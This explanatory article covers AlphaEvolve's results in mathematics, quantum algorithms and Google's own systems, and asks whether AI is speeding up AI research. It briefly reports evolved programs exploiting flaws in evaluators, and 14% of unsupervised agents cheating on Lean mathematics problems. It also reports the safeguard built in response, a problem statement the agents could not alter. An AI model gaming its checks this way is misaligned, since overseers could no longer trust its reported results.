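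In August 2026 DeepMind and outside mathematicians also used AlphaEvolve on this problem. The standard approach turns it into a huge optimization task in which any valid solution proves an upper bound on the exponent. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, first rewrote the task to run on parallel hardware, which let them handle about 7 million variables, up from 25,000 in earlier work. Their optimization program lowered the bound by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then improved that program, bringing the total reduction to 0.000162 and the bound to 2.371177.

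This is a harder test than switching off evolution and sampling from one starting program, because AlphaEvolve had to improve on strong work by experts. It contributed about 40% of the gain, and the experts contributed the rest, as well as the reformulation that made the larger search possible.

Within about two months, OpenAI proved that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, an improvement roughly 750 times as large as DeepMind's. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm that reaches the same bound, although it is also far too slow for real matrices. On 24 November OpenAI released a preprint claiming that the exponent is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that a computer has checked only part of that proof. A search guided by a score can optimize a formulation, but a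 better formulation has to come from elsewhere. AlphaEvolve had been tuning a method that theorists had refined for 40 years, while OpenAI's proof of the upper bound started from a different idea, identities for multiplying polynomials.

### From 50 problems to 67

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Many of the constructions it matched may already be optimal, so 20% probably understates how often it beat those that could be improved.

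The gains vary widely in size. The best-known one concerns the kissing number, the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. The proven upper limit is 868. In a problem about fitting small hexagons into a large one, it cut the large hexagon's side from 4.000 to 3.942. In a number theory problem posed by Paul Erdős, it lowered an upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

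Davis questions how much mathematicians learn from such records. He contrasts the 593 spheres with earlier work in which one researcher reached 592 by studying geometric symmetries, an approach that seems to Davis more likely to lead to further progress. He also complains that DeepMind described only the problems where AlphaEvolve set a record, and left out how much human time and computing each one took.

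The larger study, published in November 2025 by Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, addresses part of that complaint. It describes 67 problems, including those where AlphaEvolve fell short of known results. The system rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Georgiev and colleagues concede that experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with conventional methods. They see scale as the main advantage, because a small team can try dozens of problems without becoming specialists in each.

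The study also gives better evidence that people can learn from the results. In "generalizer mode", AlphaEvolve has to write one program that works for every size of a problem, and it scores well only if it finds a pattern. For the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks for small sets that contain a line in every direction, it found a general construction. DeepMind's reasoning system Deep Think then proved that the construction works and derived a formula for its size. A third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two constructions for related problems led Tao to write his own papers.

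### Flawed evaluators and the work of setting up a problem

Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of evaluator critical, and some of their evolved programs exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks it at only 1,000 points, a program can earn a high score with a function that dips below zero between those points. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the search keeps whatever scores best. The problem also needs a score that rises gradually as solutions improve, and AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled on problems without one.

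Accounts differ on how much human work this takes. Georgiev's team reports that setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, describes experts working over many months to discover hidden constraints and find scores that led to valid solutions. Many details of what they wanted became clear only after they saw early results. Both accounts may be accurate. Georgiev's team had less to discover because it included one of AlphaEvolve's developers and chose many problems that already came with a number to maximize or minimize.

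Researchers outside Google can run similar searches. Asankhaya Sharma released an open-source version, OpenEvolve, within weeks of AlphaEvolve's announcement, and ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve followed. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another open-source system, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems and, under equal budgets, beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine. AlphaEvolve's general method therefore does not depend on Google's private code, although the comparison with AlphaEvolve uses DeepMind's reported scores and does not control for differences in computing power.

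### Quantum algorithms with proofs in place of tests

Some candidate programs cannot be run. Today's quantum computers are too small for the most useful quantum algorithms, and ordinary computers can simulate only small or restricted cases. In November 2026, DeepMind and Google Quantum AI published a search that therefore uses proofs instead of test runs. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes a Lean library in which LLM agents write quantum programs and prove both that the programs are correct and how many resources they need to run.

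*DeepMind's AI Agents Just Made Quantum Algorithms Up to 290 Times Cheaper* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DeepMind ran several independent teams of Gemini 4 agents on each problem. The teams kept a shared notebook of results and failed approaches, and met in virtual conferences every four hours. DeepMind attributes about 39% of the gains to this exchange between teams.

A separate program rechecked every proof against a statement of the problem that the agents could not alter. DeepMind had reason to take this precaution, because in an experiment that September, 14% of agents left to themselves had cheated on mathematics problems in Lean. A proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of sample tests, but it can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement it is given, so someone still has to write that statement correctly and protect it from changes.

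The largest gain was for arcsin, a routine that many quantum algorithms use to load numbers. The team measured resource use by multiplying the number of qubits (a quantum computer's units of memory) by the number of T gates, which are especially resource-intensive operations. According to Faisal, the new routine needs 3,698 T gates and 100 qubits, for a product of about 370,000. The product for the best earlier version was over 108 million, roughly 290 times as much.

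Gains on complete scientific calculations were smaller. The computation needed for a simulation relevant to fusion energy fell by a factor of more than 11, and its memory fell from 5,650 qubits to 4,338. Computation fell by a factor of about eight for a simulation of a light-sensitive molecule and 2.5 for one of an enzyme that breaks down medicines. For parallel search, the improvement was at most a factor of 1.4. The proofs guarantee how much computation the new programs need, but the size of each gain also depends on the baseline, and the team partly constructed the baselines themselves from published work.

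## AlphaEvolve inside Google, and whether AI is speeding up AI research

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. Novikov and colleagues describe four cases: a rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centers, a kernel for training Gemini, a circuit in a TPU, and a kernel for running a finished model. A kernel is a small, heavily used program that runs one operation on an AI chip. All the figures come from Google, and outsiders would have trouble checking them because the tests depend on private workloads and hardware.

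### A scheduling rule for data centers

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns each incoming job to a machine. If a machine runs out of memory while most of its processors (CPUs) are idle, it cannot take another job and those processors go to waste. Assigning jobs is therefore a version of FunSearch's bin packing problem in which each item has two sizes, the CPU and the memory it needs.

AlphaEvolve started from the rule Google was already using and arrived at a short formula. Suppose a job would take a fraction c of a machine's free CPUs and a fraction m of its free memory. The machine's score is then

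−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favors the machine with the highest score, though it weighs other objectives too. The table works through a job that needs 4 CPUs and 8 GB of memory.

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score | Left after the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 4 CPUs, 8 GB |
| 16 CPUs, 10 GB | 0.25 | 0.8 | −4.6 | 12 CPUs, 2 GB |
| 4 CPUs, 8 GB | 1 | 1 | −4 | nothing |

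The first machine ranks above the second because its remaining CPUs and memory stay in proportion. It has room for another job of the same kind, while the second has 12 CPUs left but hardly any memory. The terms m/c and c/m produce this effect because their sum is 2 when c and m are equal and larger when they differ.

The first machine also scores higher than the third, which the job would fill exactly. The terms c and m lower the score of a machine with little room to spare, so among balanced machines the emptiest scores highest. Best fit, the standard bin packing rule, would choose the fullest machine that could still hold the job. Novikov and colleagues describe the formula as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, and it may not suit another company's data centers.

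During the search, the evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads from Google's data centers. The team then tested the formula on newer workloads that the search had not used, and introduced it everywhere after it beat the old rule. Measurements after the rollout matched the simulator's results. On average, the formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources. A mistake in the formula could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without room for it, because Borg rules out those machines first.

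Google's team chose AlphaEvolve's formula over deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and because engineers can read it, predict what it will do and debug it. Novikov and colleagues wrote that the formula had been running for more than a year by the time of the announcement in May 2025.

### Why a 23% faster kernel saves 1%

Training Gemini involves multiplying very large matrices. A chip's fastest memory cannot hold them whole, so the kernel cuts the work into tiles. Small tiles require moving data back and forth more often, but large ones may not fit. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip and the other operations running alongside.

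Engineers normally either search again for good tile sizes whenever the shapes change, which interrupts research, or write a general rule by hand. AlphaEvolve evolved such a rule. The team collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, gave half of them to AlphaEvolve and kept the other half for testing. The evaluator timed each candidate on real TPUs. The rule changes only how the kernel divides the work, not the mathematical operation it performs, so the speedup does not come from the 48-multiplication scheme.

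The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the one experts had designed, and Novikov and colleagues report that this cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up about 4% to 5% of training time. If "23% faster" means that the kernel needs 23% less time, its share was 1/23, or about 4.3%. If it means that the kernel does 1.23 times as much work per second, its running time fell by 18.7% and its share was about 5.3%.

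In a 100-day training run, then, the kernel takes about four or five days, and AlphaEvolve saves one of them. Even cutting the kernel's running time to zero would save only four or five days.

The proportional saving in engineers' time was much larger. The paper reports a drop from several months of dedicated work to days of automated experiments, although the announcement gives the starting point as "weeks".

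### A TPU circuit and an attention kernel

AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. Engineers describe circuits in a language called Verilog, and other programs turn that description into a layout of components. AlphaEvolve edited the Verilog to remove some unnecessary bits from the circuit, which engineers had already optimized heavily. TPU designers confirmed that the new version still worked correctly, and Google included it in an upcoming chip.

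However, Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the design tools used later in the process independently found the same improvement. The finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. They see the benefit as making such changes earlier, and don't report how much area or power was saved.

In the fourth case, AlphaEvolve sped up attention, the central operation in most LLMs. Google's compiler translates a program into machine instructions in stages, and AlphaEvolve edited one of the intermediate versions, which engineers normally read only when looking for bugs. For one widely used model running on graphics processors (GPUs), the edits made the attention kernel 32% faster and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs 15% faster.

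These edits could have broken the calculation, so checking mattered more than it did for the tile sizes. The evaluator compared every edited version with the original on random inputs. Random tests can miss a rare error, so human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

Novikov and colleagues do not report what share of the model's running time attention takes, so the 32% cannot be converted into an overall saving. They also do not say that this version went into use, though they do say so for the scheduling rule and the training kernel.

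### One-off savings and compounding ones

Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's proposals, so when AlphaEvolve speeds up Gemini's training, an AI system is helping to build its own successor. A 1% saving makes every later training run 1% shorter than it would have been, but the saving doesn't grow unless AlphaEvolve finds another improvement.

If AlphaEvolve cut training time by another 1% every six months, training would take about 10% less time after five years (0.99^10 = 0.904). Halving the time would take 69 such cuts, or more than 34 years. Few of them could come from the same kernel, because its remaining run time is only 3% to 4% of the original training time.

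Progress would be much faster if each improvement made the next one larger or quicker to find. For that, Gemini has to become more capable as well as need less computing, which could happen if Google spends the saved computing on more training. Novikov and colleagues suggest a more direct route, which is to train the next Gemini on the results of AlphaEvolve's searches. The new model might then write in one attempt a program that took its predecessor thousands. They expected this to improve the next AlphaEvolve too, but in 2025 it was still a proposal. They described the gains so far as "moderate" and said each round of improvement took "on the order of months".

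### Google's 2026 figures

A year after the announcement, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. Jeff Dean, then chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, said AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of chips. He did not say whether this was the circuit from the 2025 paper or how much the circuit saved.

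The update from May 2026 gives figures for three other uses:

- AlphaEvolve found better rules for what a cache, a small and fast memory, should discard when it is full. This took two days, compared with months for an earlier effort by engineers.
- In Spanner, Google's database system, it cut write amplification by 20%. Write amplification is the amount of data the system writes to storage for each unit a user asks it to save, so a ratio of 10 would fall to 8.
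- It suggested compiler changes that cut the storage space taken up by software by nearly 9%.

These are the company's own figures, and they come with less detail about tests and baselines than the 2025 paper gives. None of them shows how AlphaEvolve affected the cost or speed of training Gemini. The update also credits AlphaEvolve with rapid advances in "neural network building blocks", which would count as AI research itself, but it includes no results for them.

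Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers on July 9, 2026. As Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius explain in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (2026), customers run the evaluator themselves, on any computer, and send the scores back to AlphaEvolve. Customers in the early access program reported these gains, among others:

| Customer | Task | Reported gain |
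|---|---|---|
| Klarna (payments) | Training a large model | Twice the speed |
| Schrödinger (chemistry software) | Training and running molecular models | About four times the speed |
| JetBrains (programming tools) | Speed of its code editors | 15–20% |
| FM Logistic (warehousing) | Routes through a warehouse | 10.4% |
| Coolblue (online retail) | Forecasting demand over 28 days | Over 5% less error |

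Klarna's gain is much larger than Gemini's 1%, but AlphaEvolve could change much more at Klarna. It tried nearly 6,000 programs there in three weeks and rewrote the model's architecture, whereas for Gemini, Google let it alter only the tile sizes in one kernel.

Google selected these examples for a product launch, so they don't show how often AlphaEvolve fails. Some claims also need caution. For example, Old Dominion University reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a model of human mortality from the 1990s "with no prior knowledge of that literature", but Gemini was trained on a vast amount of published text that quite possibly included the mortality model.

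Customers still have to decide what counts as better. "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision," said Dmitrii Batkovich of JetBrains.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Some researchers and executives think recursive self-improvement has begun, meaning that AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next generation. Others accept that AI does a growing share of the work but doubt that research as a whole has become much faster.

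AlphaEvolve provides only a small part of the evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Its results show that a search guided by a reliable score can save computing resources and some engineering time. Most of the debate in late 2026 was about general coding agents, which are LLMs that write, run and correct code across a whole project, often without a single score to maximize.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that AI was automating some parts of the work, with humans still involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

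Six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had become head of Google DeepMind in August, called self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had launched four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. In Stephen Morris's interview for the Financial Times (2026), which Al Bayan published in Arabic, Kavukcuoglu also credited investments that the lab had chosen six or seven months earlier. He said that Google would not give up human oversight entirely.

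The two accounts could both be true, since AI could contribute a good deal to new models without changing the long-run trend. But the safety report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, and Kavukcuoglu gave none in the interview. He was also speaking a month after investors' doubts about Google's $205 billion spending plan had cut its parent company's value by half a trillion dollars in a day.

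Google's figures on code help explain how AI can do so much of the work without greatly speeding up research overall. AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, The News International reports, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Writing code is also only one part of research, so, as with the Gemini kernel, speeding it up has a smaller effect on the total time. If coding took up 30% of a project and AI made it three times as fast, the project would still take 80% of the original time. Most of the remaining time would be spent choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results.

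### Evidence from Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from another company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks there with access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

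Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's calculation that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

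METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this estimate substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers move faster.

Despite these doubts, the finding is hard to dismiss, because METR took no payment from Anthropic and saw far more than outsiders usually do. In a separate review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models from July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research.

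In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, all the authors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. The forecast therefore depends heavily on that estimate being right, and on the speed-up continuing as AI takes over harder parts of the work.

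### Tasks with and without a clear score

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and progress on these may be weak evidence of progress in the rest of research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but expect human and organizational change to limit the pace of AI's effects more than capability does.

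AlphaEvolve fits their distinction well. Novikov and colleagues name the need for an automatic evaluator as AlphaEvolve's main limitation. People had already decided that the Gemini kernel was worth speeding up, that running time was the right measure, and which matrix shapes should count. A researcher looking for a new way to train models has to make many such decisions before there is anything to score, and may need an expensive training run to learn whether they were good.
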